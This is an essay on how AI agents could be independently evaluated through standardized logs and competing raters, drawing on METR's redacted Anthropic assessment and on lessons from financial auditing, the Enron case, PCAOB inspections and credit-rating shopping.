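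The case for publication is strongest for evidence about the most capable models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, and that outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed, can't contribute without the evidence. Cotra, who works at the non-profit evaluator METR, also wants outsiders to be able to judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether it investigated rigorously or favored the company. Cotra concedes that staff shortages and the need to protect intellectual property rule out full transparency.

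A passenger's account of a death in the family shouldn't be public. Raters could still publish their rubrics and counts, and encryption can limit what raters see. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the content of every event by default and can disclose events one at a time. A rater could check that the log is intact and then decrypt only the refund conversations. The rater would have to choose which conversations to decrypt, because an airline could leave out the embarrassing ones.

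Even secure review carries a risk, because each rater that holds a copy of the logs gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

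### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic shows what readers lose under secure review. The assessment didn't concern an agent's conduct, but the access problem is the same. From August to October 2026, METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment but received free tokens for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

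METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

Readers can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, state that redactions had occurred, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.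 A second rater with the same access might have reached a different estimate, and the public would have had little basis for choosing between them.

METR's access did give the public information it would otherwise have lacked. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

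Redactions don't always deprive readers of this much. METR (2025), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risks, found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. Anthropic's reason for the 2026 redactions may well have been sound, since faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous. But keeping secrets from competitors also serves the company's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Under a public evidence standard, it would be better for someone other than the company under review to decide what to redact.

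### The cost of keeping everything

Public figures on the cost of logging are scarce. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, consider a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, fetch credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, but they give no price. They add that several firms hold the data and don't share it.

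Sealing the logs probably adds little processing time. *Agent Flight Recorder* set a design goal of less than a millisecond per event. Keeping a second copy takes more resources. The ledger in Dai and colleagues' later tests had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and in practice it was 2.78 times as large because it stored every rewrite of some files. Analysis can also be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time checks on model outputs once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on suspicious cases.

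They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than agents that, say, summarize meetings, and they point to network security, where engineers may log only one data packet in 1,000. But a small sample is likely to miss rare events. Suppose an airline's agent handles a million conversations a month and grants an improper refund in one of every 10,000, or 100 in all. If the airline keeps a random 1,000 conversations, the chance of catching even one improper refund is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. If it found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which could still mean 3,000 improper refunds a month. A sample of this size works well for common events. If the agent refuses a fifth of requests, 1,000 randomly chosen requests will give the refusal rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

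A sensible rule might therefore require the main fields for every payment but only a sample of full conversations, which the airline shouldn't pick. Each day, the airline could hash every conversation and give the hashes to an outside witness before anyone draws the random numbers that select which conversations it must keep in full. At 32 bytes each, a million hashes take up only 32 megabytes. If the airline then failed to produce a selected conversation, the gap would be obvious. This wouldn't catch a conversation that the airline never hashed, so the total still needs checking against a second writer's count.

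Srikumar and Nguyen want the schema to specify what operators log, who may see it and how long they keep it. An airline can delete an old conversation without breaking the hash chain if it keeps the conversation's hash, because the next link uses only the hash. But nobody can then apply a new rubric to the deleted text, so one of the split design's main advantages lasts only as long as the retention period.

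### Many raters or a favoured few

Developers currently decide who gets close access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic asks evaluators to have expertise and be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can require some redactions. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

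This concentration may simply reflect how few organizations can do the work, but it would still limit competition. A rival that wanted to challenge METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace would have to start from the redacted report. Cotra, a colleague of the METR staff who wrote the report, had also seen only the redacted version when writing *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). New raters also can't get access without a reputation, and they need access to build one. A rater that already has access has a reason not to annoy the company that granted it, even if neither pays the other.

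If operators keep this power, a nominally open market could easily shrink to a few favoured raters. The split design therefore needs a legal right of access on equal terms. Any rater that met published standards of competence and security would get the same logs, with the same redactions, at the same time as its rivals. A shared secure facility could spare small raters the expense of building their own. Under these rules, an airline's refund agent could probably have a dozen raters. Leaks about an unreleased frontier model would be more dangerous, so even a fair rule might admit only two or three raters for it.

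## What accounting shows about shared standards and private auditors

American investors have worked with something close to the split design since the 1930s. A public company publishes its accounts in a required format, a private firm checks them, and anyone can read them and decide what the company is worth.

Congress built this system after the crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies that offer securities to the public to disclose their finances, including accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required companies to keep disclosing. Congress considered having government employees do the audits. Arthur Carter, who spoke for New York's accountants at a Senate hearing, wanted private firms to do them. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, Carter answered, "Our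 conscience." Private firms got the work, and for nearly 70 years no public body routinely inspected it.

The SEC can write accounting standards itself, but it has nearly always left the job to a private body, which since 1973 has been the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The SEC recognizes FASB's rules as generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) and can override them. Since 2002 public companies have had to pay a fee that supports FASB, which used to depend on donations from accounting firms and their clients. A legislature could copy this arrangement for a log schema. A private board of engineers would write the fields, a regulator could veto them, and operators would pay a levy to fund the board. This arrangement wouldn't keep politics out of the schema. In 1994 FASB gave up a rule that would have made companies count stock options as an expense, after companies lobbied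 against it and the Senate voted 88 to 9 to oppose it. FASB didn't adopt such a rule until ten years later.

### Checking the accounts and judging the company

Auditors and analysts read the same accounts for different purposes. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the standards and are free of important errors. A company with terrible results can get a clean opinion if it reports them correctly, although the auditor must warn investors if there is serious doubt that the company will survive. An analyst mostly takes the accounts as given, forecasts profits and recommends buying or selling the shares. Two analysts can disagree without either having made a mistake, but if two auditors disagree about whether a figure complies, one is probably wrong or the standard is unclear.

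For the airline's $400 refund, an auditor would confirm that the agent's log is complete and unaltered, and an analyst would decide how much the refund should count against the agent. AI evaluators currently do some of both. METR checked Anthropic's risk report against internal data, as an auditor would, and also made its own estimate of how fast the company was improving its models. The IVOs that Kalkar and colleagues describe would be closer to auditors, because others would set their criteria.

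A rater in the split design does the analyst's job, so someone else has to do the auditor's. If each rater audited the logs itself, a dozen raters would run the same checks on the same airline. A single shared audit would be cheaper and would help small raters compete. But if that audit were bad, it would mislead every rater, which is roughly what happened with Enron.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

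Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts every year. Enron had to follow GAAP like other companies, and it designed its deals around the rules. At the time, a company could leave the debts of certain partnerships off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the partnership and had put up at least 3% of its capital. Enron set up partnerships to meet this test, and its chief financial officer ran some of them. One partnership, Chewco, had less than 3% outside money. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it should have included Chewco and other entities in its accounts, and it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million.

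A log schema could leave a similar loophole. If the law covered only an operator's own agents, an airline could send its riskiest requests to a contractor's agent and keep those actions out of its own records.

Andersen had reasons not to examine Enron's accounts too closely. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen removed Bass from Enron matters.

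The analysts did little better. On the day Enron corrected its accounts, 10 of the 15 analysts who followed it still recommended buying the shares, and many of them worked for banks that wanted Enron's business. James Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, had become suspicious a year earlier just by reading the published accounts. He worked out that Enron earned only about 7% on its capital before tax, probably less than its cost of capital, and could not understand its notes on dealings with the partnerships. This is a single case picked with hindsight, and investors who bet against companies are often wrong. But it shows that a sceptic with no connection to a company can find reasons for doubt in a standard set of accounts, even if they are partly false.

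Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Most of its clients moved to the four remaining large firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers.

### What inspectors find

Before Enron, accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system with public oversight by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit whose members the SEC appoints and whose budget it approves. The act also bars auditors from selling bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and several other services to the companies they audit. They may still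 sell tax advice to a client if its audit committee agrees.

PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, partly by risk and partly at random. For each one, they read the working papers for the more difficult areas and interview the people who did the work, rather than repeating the whole audit. The firm can't influence the selection, but it can answer a proposed finding in writing. The most serious findings, called Part I.A deficiencies, mean that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise.

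The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The 2023 figures come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), and the later ones come from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026).

| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
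| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with yearly inspections | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with less frequent inspections | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

The 2025 figures cover parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. A deficiency is a flaw in the auditor's evidence, so the accounts may still be right. The Center for Audit Quality represents auditors, and its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* counts one restatement among 312 audits. The deficiency rates probably also overstate how often ordinary audits fall short, because inspectors look for risky ones. Even so, in 2023 nearly half of the inspected audits lacked sufficient evidence, despite two decades of inspections and far more detailed standards than any AI evaluator follows.

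### A weaker overseer and better results

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. Ellis (2026) reports that the board's budget was cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026).

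The new board has also taken a lighter approach. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five under the acting chair who followed. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reports that the SEC gave final approval to an amended version of the quality control standard, which takes effect on December 15. In August the board announced that it would close its office representing investors, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

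So the best results came just as the PCAOB lost funding and independence. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked there for 12 years, doubts that audits improved as much as the figures suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years. A firm can confidentially contest draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review them. The four firms' previous reports all had the same date, but the latest are dated between May 21 and July 22, 2026. Kramer suspects that some firms got findings removed during that time, but admits that this is speculation about a secret process.

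The calculation rules out luck only if the inspectors chose comparable audits in both years, and they choose many audits by risk. If the board had been lenient only towards the largest and most influential firms, the smaller American firms with yearly inspections should not have improved even more, from 52% to 18%. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* reports that the Big Four's rate was already as low as 12% in 2020, so 8% is less strange than the trend since 2022 makes it look. However, audit regulators around the world reported slightly more audits with findings in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Either general leniency in the United States or real improvement there would fit these results.

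If an overseer of AI raters published error rates, it would face the same suspicion whenever its leadership changed. It could reduce that suspicion, without naming any operator, by publishing how it selects cases and how many draft findings it withdraws.

### New standards or stricter enforcement?

The adoption of International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) helps test whether a common standard for evidence is enough by itself to bring benefits. Many countries adopted IFRS around 2005, and trading in their companies' shares became cheaper. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) investigated why in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*.

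The researchers used quarterly data from 56 countries between 2001 and 2009. Their main measure was liquidity, or how cheaply investors can trade a share. One sign of liquidity is a small gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell. Dealers widen the gap when they fear the other side knows more than they do, so better public information should narrow it. Companies' financial years end in different months, so some firms published their first IFRS accounts two or three quarters before others. The staggered dates let the researchers separate the effect of the new accounts from other changes in the markets. They also surveyed regulators and accountants to find out when each country had made substantial changes to enforcement, such as setting up a new agency or checking accounts without waiting for a complaint.

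Liquidity rose by 18% to 23% in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, which all tightened enforcement as they adopted IFRS. That saved the median company between $110,000 and $290,000 a year in trading costs. Across all countries, IFRS had little effect. Countries that already had strong regulators but did not change enforcement showed little or no gain, which suggests that applying the standards properly was not enough to make them work.

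Two further comparisons support the same conclusion. Some companies had switched to IFRS voluntarily before it became compulsory, so their accounting hardly changed when it did. Their shares still became more liquid, but only in the EU countries that tightened enforcement. Shares also became more liquid in Japan, which tightened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS.

Christensen and colleagues warn that other reforms, such as new rules for auditors, may have accompanied the enforcement changes. They also can't rule out that enforcement helps only where good standards are already in place. A bigger problem for applying the result to AI is that every country in the study already had accounting standards, some of them close to IFRS. Agent logs have no standard, and introducing a first one should matter more than replacing one decent standard with another. The result is better evidence about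 what to do once a usable schema exists, when money would probably do more good spent on inspectors than on refining the schema.

### Changing auditors to get a better opinion

A company that expects a bad report can look for another auditor, much as a bond issuer can look for another rating agency. Earlier researchers compared companies' reports before and after a change of auditor and found little improvement, which suggested that shopping for opinions didn't work. But a company that changes auditors may be in worse trouble than one that doesn't, and might have received an even worse report if it had stayed with the old one.

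Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, compared British companies' audit reports with the ones they would probably have received if they had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. Let *p*₁ be the chance of an unfavourable report if a company changes auditors, and *p*₀ the chance if it doesn't. A company can't do both, so Lennox estimated these chances with a statistical model that used the company's financial condition and previous report. He then tested whether companies change auditors more often when *p*₁ − *p*₀ is lower.

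Suppose a struggling company has a 60% chance of a warning from its present auditor and a 45% chance from a new one. It switches and gets a warning anyway. Comparing the two auditors' reports would show no benefit, although switching lowered the risk by 15 percentage points. Lennox found that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to switch auditors, so on average they succeeded in shopping for better opinions.

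The conclusion depends on the model, and its estimates of *p*₁ and *p*₀ could be wrong if managers know about problems that don't appear in the accounts. Still, Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, found that the same kind of difference predicts when American companies dismiss their auditors. Other researchers applied the method to distressed American companies from 2004 to 2015, after Sarbanes-Oxley, and also found successful shopping. It was more common among companies that moved to an auditor outside the Big Four. In China, where audit reports name the partner in charge, companies have got better opinions by having their audit firm change the partner.

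A change of auditor can also hide bad news without anyone intending it. An earlier paper by Lennox, *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, covers British companies from 1987 to 1994 and finds that a change makes reports less accurate because the new auditor knows less about the company. A common log would help, because a new rater could read the same records as the old one from the first day. But it would not stop an airline from choosing the more lenient of two well-informed raters, which is an argument for letting someone other than the airline choose, perhaps even at random.

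### What machine-readable accounts changed

Companies once filed accounts as plain documents, and data vendors copied the figures into databases that analysts paid to use. From 2009 the SEC phased in a requirement for companies to tag each figure in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), starting with the largest. A program can now find net income in thousands of filings because every company gives it the same tag. The split design is based on the assumption that a common format will likewise make logs cheaper to analyse and so bring in more raters.

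The research on XBRL mostly supports this. *XBRL's impact on analyst forecast behavior* (Liu, Wang and Yao, 2014) found that more analysts followed companies after the requirement took effect and that their forecasts became more accurate. *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) found that small investment firms' responses to annual reports increased relative to those of large firms.

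The first effects were less encouraging. *Initial evidence on the market impact of the XBRL mandate* (Blankespoor, Miller and White, 2014) found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies that had just begun tagging. A likely reason is that sophisticated investors already had software that could use the tags, while small investors did not. The requirement took effect just after a financial crisis and covered the largest companies first, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the recovery.

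XBRL has also had trouble with extensions, which are tags a company invents when the standard dictionary doesn't have a suitable one. A program can't compare an invented tag with other companies' tags. Optional fields in a log schema would have the same weakness. American rules also don't require auditors to check XBRL tags, so mistakes such as a wrong sign or a misplaced decimal point can get through.

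The SEC puts every XBRL filing online for free, so anyone can analyse it without permission. Under secure review, only approved raters could read an airline's agent logs. The cost of getting approval and storing the logs safely might keep new raters out, even if the format were easy to read.

### Money has a common unit

Accounting measures everything in money, so it can combine a delayed delivery, a lawsuit and a good month of sales into one profit figure. Auditors can then judge whether an error matters by comparing it with that figure. A common rule of thumb treats an error as important once it exceeds about 5% of profit before tax. An airline's AI agent might wrongly pay out $400, refuse 30 bereaved passengers and reveal one customer's medical details. There is no accepted way to add these errors together, so auditors can't apply a similar percentage threshold to them.

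The difference is smaller than it looks, because many figures in accounts are estimates. Enron booked expected profits from contracts that would run for years, using its own forecasts of energy prices, so some of the dollar figures in its accounts were guesses. Raters could also count each kind of harm separately and publish the rates side by side, leaving readers to decide how much a refusal matters compared with a leak.

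Accounts also contain a cross-check, because in double-entry bookkeeping a company records every transaction twice. When the airline refunds $400, it enters a fall in cash and an equal fall in revenue, so a clerk who forgets one of them leaves the books out of balance. The check misses a transaction that nobody enters, and books can balance and still mislead, as Enron's did. But the cash entry must also match the bank's statement, which the airline doesn't write.

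This protection partly covers an agent's refunds but not its refusals. If the agent wrongly tells a grieving passenger that the airline never makes exceptions, and the passenger gives up, the books still balance and match the bank's statement. Only someone who knows the airline's policy and reads the conversation would notice the mistake.

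## How developers can shop for a favourable rating

Investors can see when a company changes auditors. A bond issuer can shop for a rating less visibly, by asking several agencies for their opinions and publishing only the best one. The developer or operator of an AI agent could do the same in a market of competing raters, especially if it paid the raters.

### Why bond issuers pay for their own ratings

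Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, which worked only as long as investors didn't pass them on. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the agencies switched to charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. By 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500 million bond could cost up to $212,500. An AI agent's grade may be a single letter, even easier to pass on than a photocopied page. Raters of agents will therefore probably end up charging developers and operators too, unless the law requires a different arrangement.

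Investors want accurate ratings, but issuers, who now pay for them, want high ones. Having a few large customers can make this conflict worse. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites an official sample of securities built from subprime mortgages, in which 12 firms had arranged 80% of the deals. An agency that offended one of those firms risked losing a lot of work. A rater that specialized in the most advanced AI models would have even fewer customers.

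### Shopping and catering

Rating shopping means that an issuer picks the most favourable of several agencies' honest opinions, whereas in catering an agency makes its opinion more favourable to win or keep business. The two often occur together, because an agency has no reason to cater unless its customer can go to another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) explains that before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank that disliked a proposed rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating secret. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis about turning down a particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings the deal needed.

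Publishing every opinion counteracts shopping because readers can see the unfavourable ones. It does much less to counteract catering, because a rater that caters never writes the unfavourable opinion down.

Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) models the effect of shopping by itself. Each agency makes an unbiased but imperfect estimate of a security's value, and the issuer sees the estimates before choosing which to publish. Agencies nearly agree about a simple security, so the issuer gains little by choosing. They disagree more about a complex one, so the highest estimate may be far above the true value. Investors who don't allow for this pay too much, even though every agency is honest. More agencies make the problem worse by giving the issuer more estimates to choose from. An AI agent that works over thousands of steps is complex in the paper's sense.

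Bolton and colleagues also model catering, in which an agency inflates a rating to earn its fee. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments default, with probability *p*. An agency gets a signal that is right with probability *e*, proposes a rating, and collects its fee only if the issuer publishes the rating. If an investment with a good rating defaults, the agency loses reputation worth *R*. An agency that sees a bad signal but reports a good one therefore expects to lose *e* × *p* × *R*, so inflating the rating is profitable whenever the fee is larger than that.

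Suppose that *e* is 80%, *p* is 10% and *R* is $5 million. The expected loss is $400,000, so a fee of $300,000 is too small to buy a false rating. If a boom halves the default rate, the expected loss falls to $200,000 and the same fee is enough. Booms also bring in more investors who take ratings at face value, which makes a good rating more valuable to the issuer.

Adding a second agency can mislead investors even if both agencies are honest. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. With one agency, a favourable report means an 80% chance that the investment is good. With two agencies, a good investment gets one favourable and one unfavourable report 32% of the time, and so does a bad one, so a split verdict leaves the chance at 50%. But if the issuer publishes only the favourable report, trusting investors still believe the chance is 80%.

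Bolton and colleagues find that, over a wide range of assumptions, two agencies serve the market worse than one, even though two provide more information. The result depends on how many investors are trusting. An insurer might well ask why an airline had published only one grade for its refund agent, but most passengers wouldn't.

### What the best of three is worth

The numbers in this illustration are invented. An agent deserves a score of 60 out of 100. Each rater's score equals 60 plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The developer hires three raters and publishes the highest score. If the errors have standard deviation *σ* and any two raters' errors have correlation *ρ*, the expected published score is

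60 + 0.846 × *σ* × √(1 − *ρ*),

where 0.846 is the average of the highest of three independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Assumption | Expected published score |
|---|---|
| One rater, whose score the developer must publish | 60 |
| Best of three, independent errors, standard deviation 10 | 68.5 |
| Best of three, common evidence halves the errors to 5 | 64.2 |
| Best of three, errors stay at 10 but correlate at 0.5 | 66.0 |

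The third and fourth rows show two ways a common log might help. Raters make smaller errors when they no longer have to guess at missing facts. They also tend to make the same mistakes when they read the same records, which leaves the developer less variety to choose from. But a shared mistake still misleads everyone, so the fourth row shows less shopping but not necessarily better ratings.

Shopping helps developers more when ratings are pass or fail. Suppose each of four raters would wrongly pass a bad agent 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If the errors follow the same normal model and correlate at 0.5, the chance is still about 44%. A law that accepted a pass from any approved rater would therefore be much weaker than the 20% error rate suggests.

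These figures assume that the developer can't tell in advance which rater will be generous. It often can, because one rater's rubric is more lenient than the others. If three raters would reliably give the same logs 55, 60 and 70, the developer hires the third. Common evidence doesn't narrow that gap, because it comes from the raters' standards.

### What happened when Fitch grew

Moody's and S&P dominated bond rating until a third agency, Fitch, began expanding in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of the ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while its share in air, water, truck and pipeline transport rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test how competition affected the two older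 agencies. They calculated Fitch's share in each industry and year from about 1.1 million bond ratings, and compared it with bond prices, later defaults and the older agencies' ratings.

The older agencies' ratings were higher where Fitch's share was higher. An increase of 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) in Fitch's share went with an average rise of 0.19 steps on the rating scale, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step. Comparing each company only with itself over time reduced the figure to about one company in nine. For individual bonds, the average rise was only 0.06 steps.

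The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Ratings also explained less of the variation in bond yields.

Shopping can't easily explain this. Moody's and S&P rated essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company couldn't suppress a bad rating by refusing to pay for it. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, which gave the agencies less reason to protect theirs.

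Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn tested several such explanations and found, for example, that accounting ratios predicted defaults just as well where Fitch's share was high, so companies there don't seem to have been harder to judge. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore weaker than the original figures suggest.

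Competition can sometimes make ratings more informative. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found this effect when S&P began rating insurance companies in competition with a single incumbent, A.M. Best. The effect of competition may also depend on which agency is competing. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The paper also finds signs that pressure from regulators weakens the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

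Competition also seems to improve the forecasts of stock analysts. Becker and Milbourn point out that investors pay these analysts indirectly and soon learn whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years after its first rating. Some grades for AI agents could be tested quickly and others only slowly. A refund agent handles many requests, so a generous grade could be shown to be wrong within weeks if someone checks it against later logs. A grade for the risk of a rare catastrophe might go untested for years, and a rater could sell many such grades in the meantime.

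### Two AAA ratings were worse than one

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices called tranches. The safest tranche gets paid first and usually receives the top rating, AAA. Before the crisis, most AAA tranches had that rating from both Moody's and S&P. Investors found the two ratings reassuring and accepted lower yields on these tranches.

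Griffin and colleagues tested whether issuers were only shopping for ratings or agencies were also catering to issuers. If issuers shop but agencies keep to their standards, a tranche with two AAA ratings should do better than a tranche with one, because it has met two agencies' standards. If agencies loosen their standards to cater to issuers, a second AAA rating guarantees nothing. Across 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, tranches with two AAA ratings did worse than those with only one, which shopping alone can't explain.

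The data include the assumptions that each agency fed into its model for 716 of the deals. On average, the agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30%, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57%. These differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5% when entered in the same model, yet the published ratings nearly always matched.

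The agencies reached the same ratings by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P typically approved about 7% more than its own model supported. When S&P's assumptions about the assets were more generous by the same margin, Moody's added 3.5%. Larger adjustments predicted more downgrades later, which suggests that the agencies were not adjusting for good reasons that their models left out.

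Ratings shopping still played some part in the crisis. Griffin and colleagues cite Benmelech and Dlugosz, who found that asset-backed securities with only one rating suffered more downgrades. This would be expected if issuers had hidden a worse opinion from a second agency.

Under the split design, catering would be harder to recognize from agreement alone, because honest raters who read the same logs should often agree. But how a rater reached its grade would be easier to check. Griffin and colleagues had to collect both agencies' assumptions deal by deal, and they recommend that agencies publish their assumptions, methods, fees and discretionary changes. If a rater of AI agents published its rubric, any other approved rater could apply it to the same logs. If the result was a C and the published grade was a B, the difference would at least need explaining.

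### Ratings that the public never sees

Shopping is easiest when nobody outside the deal sees the ratings. American life insurers increasingly buy bonds and loans with private letter ratings, which an agency gives to the issuer or a few investors and doesn't publish. S&P Global (2026), part of a group that rates bonds itself, reports that these investments made up 9.7% of the bonds US life insurers acquired in one quarter, or nearly $30 billion. About 95% of these investments counted as investment grade. The rating helps determine how much capital an insurer must hold, so the insurer, like the issuer, gains from a high rating.

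The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, can compare some private ratings with grades from its own analysts. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that 109 securities moved from the NAIC's own grading to a private rating in 2023. About 97% got a higher grade, and the average gain was 2.74 notches, where a notch is one step on the scale. This doesn't prove that private raters are that lenient in general, because the securities that stood to gain were the most likely to move and the regulators' analysts may have been too strict. But if the owners chose to move the securities that would gain most, they were shopping for favourable ratings.

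Private ratings have since become more common, rising from 25% of the filings the NAIC reviewed in 2023 to 42% in 2024, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*. Insurers are supposed to submit a report explaining each private rating, but NAIC staff (2025) wrote that a very large number of ratings had no such report at the end of the previous year. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in 2025 that private ratings from smaller agencies could overstate the quality of insurers' investments.

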